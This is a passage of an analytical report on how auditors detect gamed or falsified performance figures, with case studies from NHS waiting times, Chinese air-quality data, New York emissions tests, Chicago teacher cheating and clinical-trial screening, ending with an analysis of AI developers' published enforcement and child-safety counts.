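The IFS, where two of the economists worked, reports in its summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients inside the window, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the limit to before it. The average wait across all patients fell by seven minutes, which implies that the target moved about 12% of them.

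These estimates rely on the recorded times being accurate. If clerks had falsified all the earlier departure times and no patient had left sooner, the method would have given the same 21 minutes. The researchers therefore needed other evidence that patients actually left sooner.

One argument against falsification is that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. If hospitals could alter times freely, these hospitals would have altered a few more and avoided the fines. This is good evidence against unlimited falsification, but staff may have dared to change only a few records, or some hospitals may have cheated while others did not.

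They also checked the last digits of the waits in minutes and concluded that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. Since the target appears to have moved 12% of patients, false times would account for less than a twelfth of the moves. But this check works only if people who invent times favour certain digits. It would miss a clerk who spread false times evenly from 230 to 239 minutes, because every last digit would appear equally often.

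### Deaths and admissions

Ward admissions, costs and deaths all spike among patients recorded as leaving just before four hours. This is Gruber and colleagues' best evidence that care changed, but falsified times could also cause these spikes, contrary to their argument. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so moving their records across the limit would raise the death rate just before it, even if their care stayed the same.

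The study's main calculation allows for this. Let s be the share of patients recorded in the hour before the limit who would have left after it without the target. Let m₁ be the death rate among the patients who would have left in that hour anyway, and m₂ the rate among those who would have left later. If the target changed nothing except the recorded times, the death rate in that hour should be:

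Expected rate = (1 − s) × m₁ + s × m₂

In an invented example, s is 40%, m₁ is 2.2% and m₂ is 4%. If a hospital only altered its records, its expected rate would rise from 2.2% to 2.9%, with the same number of deaths. A rate below 2.9% would need another explanation.

The expected rate of death within 30 days was 2.9%, and the actual rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of 14%. The dates of death came from national records, not from the hospitals. The expected admission rate was 37.9%, and the actual rate was 4.6 percentage points higher. Recording a false time cannot change whether a patient is admitted or survives.

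Selective falsification would be unlikely to produce both results. If staff mainly changed the recorded times of admitted patients, the admission rate before the limit would rise, but so would the death rate, because 5% of admitted patients died within 30 days, compared with 2% of all patients.

The pattern across diagnoses also suggests that waits really fell. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, deaths fell most where recorded waits fell most, and how much admissions rose made no clear difference. IFS reports the largest reductions in deaths among patients with sepsis, stroke and diseases of the blood vessels, which need fast treatment. There was no effect for several cancers, where an hour in the emergency department matters less. False times would produce this pattern only if staff had also chosen which times to change based on patients' chances of survival.

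Not all of the changed work helped patients. The extra admissions raised the cost per affected patient by about 5% but led to no significant increase in procedures or nights in hospital, so Gruber and colleagues think that many were just placeholders to stop the clock. The King's Fund, a health policy charity, notes that staff might have avoided some of these admissions with more time to plan an alternative.

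### Doubts about the result

The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that patients who left earlier because of the target were as sick as those who still left late. In the invented example, an actual death rate of 2.5% could mean that leaving earlier cut the moved patients' risk from 4% to 3%. It could equally mean that doctors moved the patients who were fit to move and kept the sickest in the department, so the moved patients' risk was 3% all along and the target saved no lives.

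Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption using characteristics that the target could not have changed. They found no significant difference in age, arrival by ambulance or predicted risk of death. The moved patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too cautious. Doctors also had little choice about whom to move, since a typical department had only three or four patients near the limit at a time. But the characteristics used to predict deaths explain only 6% of the variation in who died, and doctors at the bedside know much more about their patients than these characteristics show.

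Deaths in the department also raise doubts about the recorded times. *A&E treatment time analysis* (Raspin, 2016) found more than 300 recorded deaths in the 239th minute after arrival, but fewer than 25 in the 241st, in a year of English data up to July 2015. Some of these times are probably false, because doctors cannot hurry a death to meet a target, though staff may have entered when the body left the department, which they could bring forward. The deaths are also far too few to show how common false times were, because more than a million patients a year left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

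The counterfactual distribution is uncertain too, because there are no systematic data on waits from before the target and the excluded window is more than three and a half hours wide. The estimate assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors made some of those patients wait longer to prioritize patients near the limit, the true saving would be smaller. The researchers found no sign of this when they examined how queues near the limit affected new arrivals. Starting the window anywhere from 160 to 200 minutes also made little difference to the estimate. Gruber and colleagues had put the reduction at 19 minutes in a 2018 version of the paper.

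That version also shows a hospital in California with no spike at four hours, which supports the view that the target caused the English spike but does not show whether the recorded times were true. *New Zealand's emergency department target* notes that many commentators credit the English target because English departments became much faster while Scottish and Welsh ones, which did not have it, failed to improve. Such comparisons between countries also leave the accuracy of the times unsettled, because they generally rest on times that hospital staff recorded.

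The long-term benefit is less certain than the short-term one. Deaths within a year fell by 3.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6% to a slight rise. IFS used this estimate to calculate that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13, so its total is also very uncertain. The evidence that staff changed their work is much firmer, because the extra admissions alone show it.

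### China's "Blue Sky" days

In the 2000s, Chinese cities measured and reported their own air pollution. The government counted a day as a "Blue Sky" day if a city's pollution index was 100 or lower, and judged local officials by the number of such days.

Andrews (2008), in *Inconsistencies in air quality metrics*, attributed Beijing's reported improvement in 2006 and 2007 to a shift in daily readings from just above the limit to just below it, and to the city's new use of monitoring stations in less polluted areas. Switching to such stations improves the reported figure even if every reading is accurate and the air is no cleaner.

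Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, found a jump at 100 in the air pollution index figures of 37 large cities. The index still rose and fell with visibility and satellite haze measurements, so it contained real information about pollution. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a 2026 presentation on Chinese pollution control, cites Ghanem and Zhang (2014) for similar bunching at the cutoff and attributes it to local authorities directly manipulating the data.

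A pile-up below 100 could also come from real cuts in pollution. A city that expects a reading of 103 can close factories or restrict traffic for the day. Satellite data can help distinguish the two explanations. If the air on days with a reported index of 98 is as hazy as on days with 103, the city probably changed the number, but if it is clearer, the city may have cut pollution. Satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not particles at street level, so a single day's comparison means little. An average over many days is more reliable.

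From 2013 to 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated air-quality stations, so local officials no longer controlled the readings. Cities switched on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used those dates for 654 separate before-and-after comparisons. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher, so the earlier reports had been about a quarter lower than the automated readings.

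Bunching at the Blue Sky limit could not have revealed understatement on this scale. If officials lowered one reading in ten by 5% to get it under the limit, the average would fall by only 0.5%. A gap of 35% means the older figures were too low over a much wider range. This kind of error can leave no visible break at any threshold, as when an ambulance service starts its clock late.

Real air pollution would not rise suddenly in each city on the day it switched systems, and a national change in the weather or the economy is an unlikely cause because cities switched on different dates. A change of equipment is harder to rule out, because new instruments may give higher readings than old ones in the same air. An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found that the understatement was larger in poorer and more polluted cities. A difference between instruments would not obviously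 depend on income, although poorer cities may have had worse equipment. Running both systems side by side at the same sites would settle the question.

The false figures probably did harm. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had taken too few precautions because they believed the earlier reports.

Cities still had a reason to cheat after monitoring was automated. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* discusses research on a later reform in which collusive ties formed through procurement, and under-reporting followed. Automated instruments help only as long as the people who install and maintain them are independent of the city being monitored.

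### A tightened standard for car exhausts

In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust for pollutants. A garage has a reason to pass a dirty car, because a satisfied owner is likely to come back for other repairs. On 1 April 2003 the state tightened its limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides but not for carbon monoxide. For cars built between 1983 and 1990, for example, the limit in the main hydrocarbon test fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile.

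Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, used this change to check whether the results followed the limit. They examined each car's first reported test of the year, so repairs after a failed test could not affect the results. The table groups the older cars by which standard their reported emissions would have met.

| Reported emissions, cars built 1983–1990 | January–March 2003 | April–June 2003 |
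|---|---|---|
| Met the old and new standards | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Met only the old standard | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Met neither | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Number of tests | 94,945 | 117,857 |

If the cars and the testing had stayed the same, about 14.5% of cars would still have fallen between the two limits after the change, and would now have failed. Only 5.9% fell in that range, nearly 60% fewer than expected. Almost all of the missing cars had results that met the new standard. The failure rate rose to 21% instead of doubling to 29%.

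Repairs before the test, which would have been a real improvement, are unlikely to explain the shift. It was already visible in the first business hours of 1 April, and repairs to thousands of cars would not all finish overnight. Owners also had little reason to pay for repairs in advance, because a retest after repairs was free. Pierce and Snyder found no rush to test older cars before the deadline, so the missing cars had not come in early.

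Inspectors could also have raised pass rates quickly and legitimately by warming up engines more carefully, since catalytic converters work poorly when cold. Pierce and Snyder think this unlikely because many of the extra passes had very low readings, not readings just under the new limit. They suspect that inspectors cheated, for example by testing a clean car in place of a dirty one. If so, an analyst who looked only for bunching just below the limit would have missed many of the false results.

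The reported tests cannot show which method the inspectors used. To allow for equipment failures, New York let them abandon a car's first test twice without reporting it. An inspector could therefore see that a car was about to fail, stop the test, make an illegal adjustment and report only the later result.

Evidence from outside the data makes fraud more plausible. A covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 found that nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another. When Massachusetts retested cars itself, their emissions were substantially higher than the garages had reported. Pierce and Snyder also mention a 2010 report that 40 New York facilities had received citations for falsifying more than 20,000 inspections. This evidence confirms that garages used the methods Pierce and Snyder suspect, but it doesn't show how many of the April 2003 results were false.

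### Evidence that can decide between the explanations

The most direct check is to measure the same event independently. In *Accuracy of staff-initiated emergency department tracking system timestamps*, an observer timed the movements of patients and staff, and researchers compared those times with the ones that staff had typed and the ones that sensor badges had recorded. If the observer's times have the same spike at the limit, false entries cannot explain it. The observations should be unannounced, because staff may record times more carefully when watched. Researchers have checked exam results the same way, by retesting school classes.

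Linked outcomes, such as deaths from a national register, can rule out the explanation that staff changed only the records. The analyst has to predict how the outcomes would look if only the records had changed, as Gruber and colleagues did, because a spike in deaths or admissions is not enough evidence. If the outcomes match that prediction, the work may still have changed in ways that did not affect them. If they differ, the analyst also has to rule out the possibility that staff chose healthier or sicker patients.

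Moving the threshold can rule out causes unrelated to the target, such as a habit of rounding to a particular number. If the results follow the new threshold immediately, the move also rules out real improvements that take time, such as car repairs. But it cannot separate false times from hurried work when staff can hurry at once. If the four-hour limit became three hours tomorrow, doctors could work faster and clerks could enter false times that same morning.

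Automated recording prevents people from typing false values. If the figures change suddenly on the day it replaces manual entry, with no change in the work, this suggests that the old entries were wrong, and the size of the change shows by how much. If the spike remains, false typing probably did not cause it, since hurried work would produce the same spike on an automatic clock. The analyst still has to check that the instruments are correctly placed and calibrated and that nobody can adjust them.

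Edit logs keep the earlier versions of a record and show who changed it and when, so they can prove that staff altered particular entries, such as the response times at Wiltshire's ambulance service. A complete log with no edits rules out later alteration, but the original entry may still be false. Auditors should therefore also compare each stated time with when it was entered. If someone enters a departure at 3 hours 58 minutes when the patient has already waited 4 hours 40, the entry needs an explanation, though busy staff often complete records late. The log must also include abandoned entries, or auditors will miss cases like New York's unreported tests. Where staff changed a category instead of a time, blind re-coding can show whether the original or the edited label fits the case.

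## How often these tests are wrong, and how they are evaded

Edit logs, independent measurements and blind re-coding are expensive, so an auditor usually runs a statistical test on every organisation and investigates only those the test flags. The number of flagged organisations that are honest depends on the base rate, the share of all organisations that are gaming their figures.

Suppose an auditor tests 200 organisations, of which 5%, or ten, are gaming. Her test has 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags eight of the ten gaming organisations and 9.5 of the 190 honest ones, so fewer than half of those flagged are gaming. The next table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

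| Share gaming | Gaming and flagged | Honest and flagged | Share of flagged organisations that are gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| 20% | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| One third | 53.3 | 6.7 | 89% |

The last row matches the inspectorate's estimate that about a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. A flag from a test like this would usually have been right for those services, but it would usually be wrong in an industry where gaming is rare. Auditors seldom know in advance how common gaming is.

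The 5% false-positive rate is also an assumption, and it holds only if the auditor has described honest data correctly. If rounding or a badly fitted curve raises the true rate to 20%, the test flags 38 honest organisations alongside the eight guilty ones, and only 17% of its flags are correct.

### Running several tests

An auditor who runs three independent tests on an honest organisation has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). Requiring the tests to agree reduces this chance. The table below uses the same 200 organisations and assumes that each test has 80% power to detect the gaming by the ten guilty ones.

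| Rule for flagging | Gaming and flagged | Honest and flagged | Share of flagged organisations that are gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three tests | 9.9 | 27.1 | 27% |
| At least two | 9.0 | 1.4 | 87% |
| All three | 5.1 | 0.02 | Over 99% |

Requiring two tests to agree works less well than the calculation suggests, because tests on the same records are rarely independent. Staff who round times to the nearest five minutes can trigger both a density test and a last-digit test, so agreement between those two adds little evidence. And if only one of the three tests can detect what the ten organisations are doing, the two-test rule catches fewer than one of them on average and still flags 1.4 honest ones.

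The auditor can instead run one test and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. In the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, she ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate at 10%, she compares the smallest with 0.0005 (10% divided by 200), the next with 0.001, the next with 0.0015 and so on. She finds the largest p-value below its limit and flags that organisation and every one ranked before it. In the example she would flag about four organisations, nearly all of them guilty, but would miss six or seven of the ten guilty ones.

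A stricter rule divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The limit is then 0.00025, and she would catch fewer than two of the ten.

The right rule depends on what follows a flag. Nine or ten false alarms may be acceptable for finding eight cases if a flag leads to a private request for records, but they are not acceptable if it leads to a fine or a headline. Under any rule, the auditor has to count every test she tried, including those with other bandwidths and subgroups that gave no result.

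### The Chicago retest

Researchers seldom check how often a forensic test is right. Crone (2025), a psychology thesis from York University in Toronto, reports that no earlier research had examined how well fraud-detection tools separate fraudulent articles from legitimate ones. A test for detecting cheating by teachers in Chicago is one of the few that researchers have checked thoroughly.

From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff could lose their jobs if the school did not improve. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had altered answer sheets or given pupils the answers. The researchers' data included every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave in the city's yearly tests from 1993 to 2000.

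They combined two indicators. One looks for a large rise in a class's scores that disappears the next year, because real learning mostly lasts and altered answers do not:

Fluctuation = gₜ² + (1 − gₜ₊₁)²

Here gₜ is the class's rank among all classes for its average gain in year t, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and gₜ₊₁ is the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later. The other indicator combines four measures of suspicious answers:

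- an unlikely block of identical answers
- a high overall similarity between pupils' answers
- a similarity that is much higher on some questions than on others
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong

The share of classes with large score fluctuations barely changed with how suspicious their answers were, except among the most suspicious classes, where it rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the flat part of this relationship into that range and counted the excess above it as cheating. Depending on the cutoffs, they estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year. When they shuffled real pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating.

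*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a retest in spring 2002 for which the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose classes. They used that year's score gains and answers, since the next year's scores did not yet exist. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets. The results are in points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

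| Classes | Number | Original gain, reading | Change on retest, reading | Change on retest, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not tested |
| Large gains only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | – |

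The comparison classes make this convincing. Pupils knew the retest did not count, but the random classes fell by only 2.3 points, so a lack of effort cannot explain a fall of 16. Unusually high scores also tend to drop on any second test, because luck contributed to them. That might explain part of the difference in reading, where the suspected classes had started with larger gains than the "large gains only" group. In maths, the two groups' original gains were almost equal (30.0 and 28.8), but the suspected classes still fell three times as far.

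Chicago investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on average. The Chicago Maroon reported that six teachers lost their jobs and three principals received reprimands. Investigators could use the drop in scores to identify a class, but not to tell who had altered its answer sheets.

The retest also showed which signs deserved the most weight. Being in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a fall of about ten points. Blocks of identical answers predicted a fall of only three or four points, though they look like strong evidence.

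The number of cheating teachers the method missed is much less certain, because only 41 of the retested classes were controls. None of the four classes named in anonymous tips would have qualified based on its answers or gains, but their scores also fell. In simulations, the method caught fewer than 60% of teachers who corrected the same six consecutive answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of good teachers whose pupils made equally large gains.

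### The dispute over clinical trials

Carlisle's screen of medical trials never had a test like Chicago's. For each baseline measurement, such as age or weight, it calculates a p-value for the difference between the treatment groups. It converts each p-value to a z-score and combines the k scores into one:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

An extreme result means that the groups are either too different or too alike for random allocation, depending on its direction. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 published trials. According to Retraction Watch (2017), 95 of them were beyond his cutoff of one in 10,000, when about one at most would be expected by chance.

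In an accompanying editorial, the Australian anaesthetists John Loadsman and Tim McCulloch wrote of "miscreants" and predicted that more authors would be "getting their tap on the shoulder". Retraction Watch posted a list of the flagged papers within days. *Anesthesiology* had published 12 of them. Its editor, Evan Kharasch, and its statistical consultant, Timothy Houle, called Carlisle's article "ethically questionable and a disservice to the authors", according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. They objected that the method could flag sound trials and was not a valid way to detect fabrication.

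Their statistical objection has merit, because the formula assumes that the z-scores are independent, and heavier patients also tend to be taller. If seven scores have an average correlation of 0.2, the variance of Z is 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 instead of 1, and a result that should occur once in 10,000 honest trials occurs about once in 165. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, confirm that proving a table is inconsistent with chance is extremely difficult without knowing these correlations.

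Labelling errors can be just as misleading. In two groups of 100 patients each, whose ages have a standard deviation of ten years, each average age has a standard error of one year. A one-year difference between the averages is unremarkable, at 0.7 standard errors of the difference. If the paper prints the standard error in a column headed "standard deviation", the same difference appears to be seven standard errors.

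*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* measured the effect of these problems in 568 trials from 2022. The method put 26.2% of the trials in the extreme 10% of the range. Allowing for mislabelled standard errors reduced this to 20.6%. Separately, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between all the variables in a trial reduced it to 12.5%, and assuming 0.8 reduced it to 9.2%, slightly below what chance would produce. Correlations that high across a whole table are unlikely, so something else is probably wrong with some of the trials, but the number of excess flags can't be used to estimate how many trials are fraudulent.

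The most extreme results can be the least informative. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (Barnett, 2023) describes a program that screened 2,245 published trials. Barnett examined the three most extreme results in each direction, and all six had an explanation other than fabrication, such as a table the program had misread, proportions labelled as percentages, or a study that was not a randomised trial. Some less extreme results were more worrying because the groups were strikingly similar on every measurement.

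Barnett also simulated honest trials. One test, related to Carlisle's method, checked whether a table's p-values were evenly spread. It wrongly flagged 44% of the honest trials with skewed data. Barnett's own model rarely gave false alarms, but it detected only 16% of simulated trials in which half the figures had been copied from one group to the other.

Klein, Yentis and Clyburn (2018), the current and former editors of *Anaesthesia* and the president of the association behind it, replied that the journal had never rejected an article because of the screen alone, that a flag always led to a request for the original data, and that many flags turned out to come from authors' errors. This is a good defence of how the journal treats new submissions, but it does not answer the complaint about the 2017 list, which put authors under public suspicion before anyone had examined their data.

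By July 2019, journals had retracted at least ten of the flagged papers and corrected six, including one in *Anesthesiology* whose authors had reported wrong p-values and lost their original data. The screen had found real faults, but most flagged papers remained unresolved.

### How knowing a test weakens it

Someone who knows which pattern an auditor is looking for can avoid producing it. In the invented ambulance service, staff alter 140 late calls. If these all come from the minute after the target, the number of calls in that minute falls by 26%. If staff pick them at random from all the late calls and scatter the false times well below eight minutes, the number falls by only 9%. Even with 50,000 calls, a density test would detect a drop of that size only about half the time. A manager can also pass a dispersion test by drawing monthly counts from a Poisson random-number generator, because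 the false counts then vary as much as real ones should.

Cheaters can lower their chance of detection by scattering their changes. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations of a teacher correcting six answers for half the class, the detection rate fell from nearly 60% when the questions were consecutive to 34% when they were scattered.

Loadsman and McCulloch thought it would be quite easy to invent baseline data that passed Carlisle's test. Andrew Klein, the journal's editor, told Retraction Watch that imitating natural variation is extremely difficult, and that many authors still submit plagiarised text even though anyone can use the software that detects it. Both views can be right, because passing one known test is easy, but invented data also have to fit everything else known about the subject.

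*Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) examines data from a retracted experiment in which car owners reported their mileage. Someone had apparently copied half the records and added a random number of up to 1,000 miles to each copy to hide the duplication. Real owners often round their mileage to the nearest hundred, and the added noise removed this rounding from the copies, which helped expose them. But whoever did it probably did not expect an audit, so the case is weak evidence about people who prepare for one.

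Feedback can also help evaders. Scientific American describes a South Korean trial that one journal rejected after Carlisle found that the patient data did not match the summary. The researchers then submitted it with different patient data to Carlisle's own journal, which rejected it after he recognised it. A third journal published the trial and did not retract it until 2017.

### Secret tests, random audits and second sources

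Keeping a test secret makes it harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) found that some researchers had adapted the method to yes-or-no measurements in a way that made the p-values wrong by orders of magnitude. Critics could discover this only because the method was public. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to publish the general method and its error rates, but not the cutoffs or the months she will examine. She can also deposit the full test with an independent body beforehand, to prove that she did not design it around one organisation's figures.

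Random audits are harder to evade, because no way of arranging the data changes the chance of selection. They also treat everyone alike and give an estimate of how common gaming is, but they mostly examine honest organisations. Chicago used to choose most of its roughly 100 yearly retests at random. If 200 of its nearly 7,000 classes were cheating, such a sample would include about three of them, and each cheating class would have about a 1.4% chance of being picked.

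Targeting finds more cases but can be unfair in other ways. Chicago later retested the classes with the largest gains, which put its best teachers under suspicion as well as those who had cheated. In 2002 principals at heavily targeted schools objected, so officials limited the number of retests in any one school, and a few principals and parents refused altogether. That made cheating across a whole school harder to find. Graph Paper Diaries' *Carlisle Method Take 3* (2026) explains that when *Anaesthesia* began routinely requesting patient data in 2019, it did so for only seven countries. Honest authors in Egypt or Japan therefore faced a demand that authors elsewhere did not.

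Comparing several data sources is the hardest check to evade. The ambulance staff who scatter their false times can pass the density test, but they still have to record some 15-minute journeys as seven-minute ones, which would conflict with a telephone log or vehicle tracking data. Such comparisons cost money and can intrude on the privacy of patients or employees. They also lead to uneven scrutiny, because auditors can find more discrepancies in organisations that keep thorough records.

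### What should follow a flag

A flag is a reason to audit, and the audit needs new evidence, because repeating the same analysis on the same records will repeat the same mistake. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the auditor checks the 17.5 flagged organisations against an independent source, again with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. She confirms 6.4 of the eight guilty ones and wrongly confirms about 0.5 of the 9.5 honest ones. The guilty share rises from 46% of those flagged to 93% of those confirmed.

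*Fabrication in a study about honesty* recommends that the statistician first check the raw data, if possible against an independent record, then check that the file used for the analysis follows from them, and finally check the analysis itself. She reports her findings, separating fact from opinion, and the people who commissioned the review decide whether anyone meant to deceive. The person responsible may be at any level. In one of Carlisle's cases, a medical student had invented the data without the other researchers' knowledge.

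The auditor should secure the original records and edit logs before she tells the organisation about the flag, so that nobody can change them to fit an explanation. After that, she has little reason for secrecy and should show the organisation her data, the exact test and cutoff, and the figures she would expect from honest reporting. She should also disclose how many organisations and tests she tried. The organisation needs those numbers to judge whether it is one of the 9.5 expected to be flagged by chance.

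The organisation also needs time to reply, access to its own records and the right to have a statistician of its choice repeat the calculation. The auditor has a stake in her test being right, so someone else, who is also independent of the organisation, should judge the reply. According to Graph Paper Diaries, Carlisle found that universities were often reluctant to investigate their own researchers.

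Publication should wait until the organisation has answered, unless people are in danger in the meantime. If the auditor finds an innocent cause, she should record it and correct the test, as Jacob and Levitt proposed to do with their weights after the retest. Missing records are harder to deal with, because they can hide gaming but can just as easily leave an honest organisation unable to clear itself. If a rule already sets which records must be kept and for how long, the auditor can at least establish a breach when they are missing, without having to prove gaming.

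## Testing AI developers' incident and enforcement counts

AI developers publish some counts of their own enforcement, such as the number of accounts they have banned. Their reports of serious incidents mostly go to regulators, who keep them confidential, so outsiders can test only the enforcement counts. Incident reports are a likelier target for gaming because they have cutoffs and deadlines, which give a company a clear reason to leave a case out or change its date. A count of bans has no pass mark, and a high one can suggest either a vigilant company or a widely misused product, so it isn't obvious whether a company would want to raise or lower it.

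### Anthropic's half-yearly figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes safety figures on its Transparency Hub, a web page that it updates about every six months. The February 2025 edition gives figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The table also includes figures from the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions. The last column shows what Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in the United States.

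| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Overturned bans as a share of appeals | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 reports |

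Most of the statistical tests cannot be run on these figures. Anthropic rounds its counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans to two or three significant digits, which removes the last digits needed to check for invented numbers. The child-safety counts are exact, but a last-digit test needs about 170 counts and there are only seven, including a breakdown for 2026.

A dispersion test detects figures that vary too little, so it doesn't help with the four ban counts, whose dispersion index is about 22 million when chance alone would give about 3. An interrupted time series doesn't help either. Estimating a starting level, a trend and a jump from four points leaves one degree of freedom, so a jump would have to be almost 13 times its standard error to be significant.

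An auditor can still check whether the parts of a count add up to the reported total. Anthropic divides its 15,079 reports for early 2026 into 12,614 from matching files against known abuse material, 2,018 from software that recognises new material, and 193 about other kinds of exploitation. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total. The gap may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI includes supplementary reports about earlier cases in its total, and Anthropic may do the same but leave them out of the breakdown. The auditor would need to ask Anthropic whether it does.

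### Changes in what the figures count

In both 2025 editions, Anthropic describes acting against users who violate its Usage Policy. The January 2026 edition adds violations of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which covers where people may use its products. If the count follows this wording, someone banned for using Claude in an unsupported country would be counted in the late 2025 total but not in earlier ones. But the wording describes when Anthropic acts rather than which bans it counts, so the earlier totals may already have included such cases.

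The wider grounds could help explain why bans doubled in late 2025. They cannot alone explain the nearly eightfold rise that followed, because the wording did not change again. More users, better detection or a wave of fake accounts could each have contributed. The appeal rate is weak evidence against the idea that most of the extra bans hit accounts whose owners never appeal. Such bans should have lowered the rate, but it was 3.6 appeals per 100 bans in late 2025 and 3.5 in early 2026.

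The child-safety count rose from 613 to 5,005 during 2025, and Anthropic changed its description of its methods at the same time. In August the company mentioned only hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a list of known abuse material. In January it added classifiers, which can recognise material not on any list.

The 2026 breakdown suggests that the new classifiers, though an obvious innocent explanation for the increase, were not the main one. Hash-matching produced about 84% of the reports in early 2026. The same share of the content in late 2025 would be about 4,200 pieces, nearly seven times the total for the previous half-year. Either the classifiers' share was much larger in 2025, or hash-matching was finding far more than before, perhaps because people uploaded more files or Anthropic checked more of them.

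In 2026 Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. OpenAI publishes both counts, which shows how much the choice can matter. The next table gives OpenAI's figures for early 2024, as reported in Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, for early 2025, as published by OpenAI, and for early 2026, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

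| OpenAI, January–June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

Between early 2024 and early 2025, the number of reports OpenAI made increased 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content in them increased only 23-fold. A company could therefore make its increase look larger or smaller by choosing which of the two to count. The number of pieces of content Anthropic reported in 2026 tripled from the previous half-year if each report contained one piece, but rose tenfold if each contained 3.4.

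OpenAI's page gives no totals for bans or appeals, so the rest of Anthropic's table cannot be compared with it. Google publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC but, according to Ars Technica, not the percentage related to AI.

### Overturned bans

The share of appeals that succeeded fell from 4.2% in late 2024 to 2.9% in early 2025, a difference of about 9.5 standard errors. Rounding cannot account for the fall. The 1,500 overturned bans could be anything from 1,450 to 1,549, and the other figures have similar ranges, but even the combination that shrinks the gap most leaves it at 6.7 standard errors.

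The later rise from 2.9% to 3.3% is less certain. It is 3.4 standard errors when calculated from the published figures, but those are rounded, and the exact figures could give anything from 0.9 to 6.0. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing unrounded figures. The rise to 10.6% in 2026 is more than 50 standard errors, which is too large for rounding to matter.

These calculations treat every appeal as independent, which is doubtful. Suppose a faulty filter bans many accounts at once, and each mistake of this kind leads to 50 successful appeals. The 1,500 and 1,000 overturned bans would then come from only 30 and 20 mistakes, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the rise in 2026 would still be about seven standard errors.

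A real change in the share of appeals that succeed could have several causes. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate in 2026, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or one large mistake may have produced most of the successful appeals. A low rate does not prove that the bans were accurate, because a company can keep the rate low by rejecting appeals it should uphold. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. That is about three times Anthropic's highest rate, but most of those decisions probably concerned posts and advertisements rather than account bans.

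An auditor could separate some of these explanations by having 200 appeals from each of the last two half-years re-coded blind under one version of the policy. If the share of wrongful bans among appeals really rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. If the re-coders found no rise, a change in Anthropic's standard for granting appeals would be the likelier cause.

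### Other records of the same events

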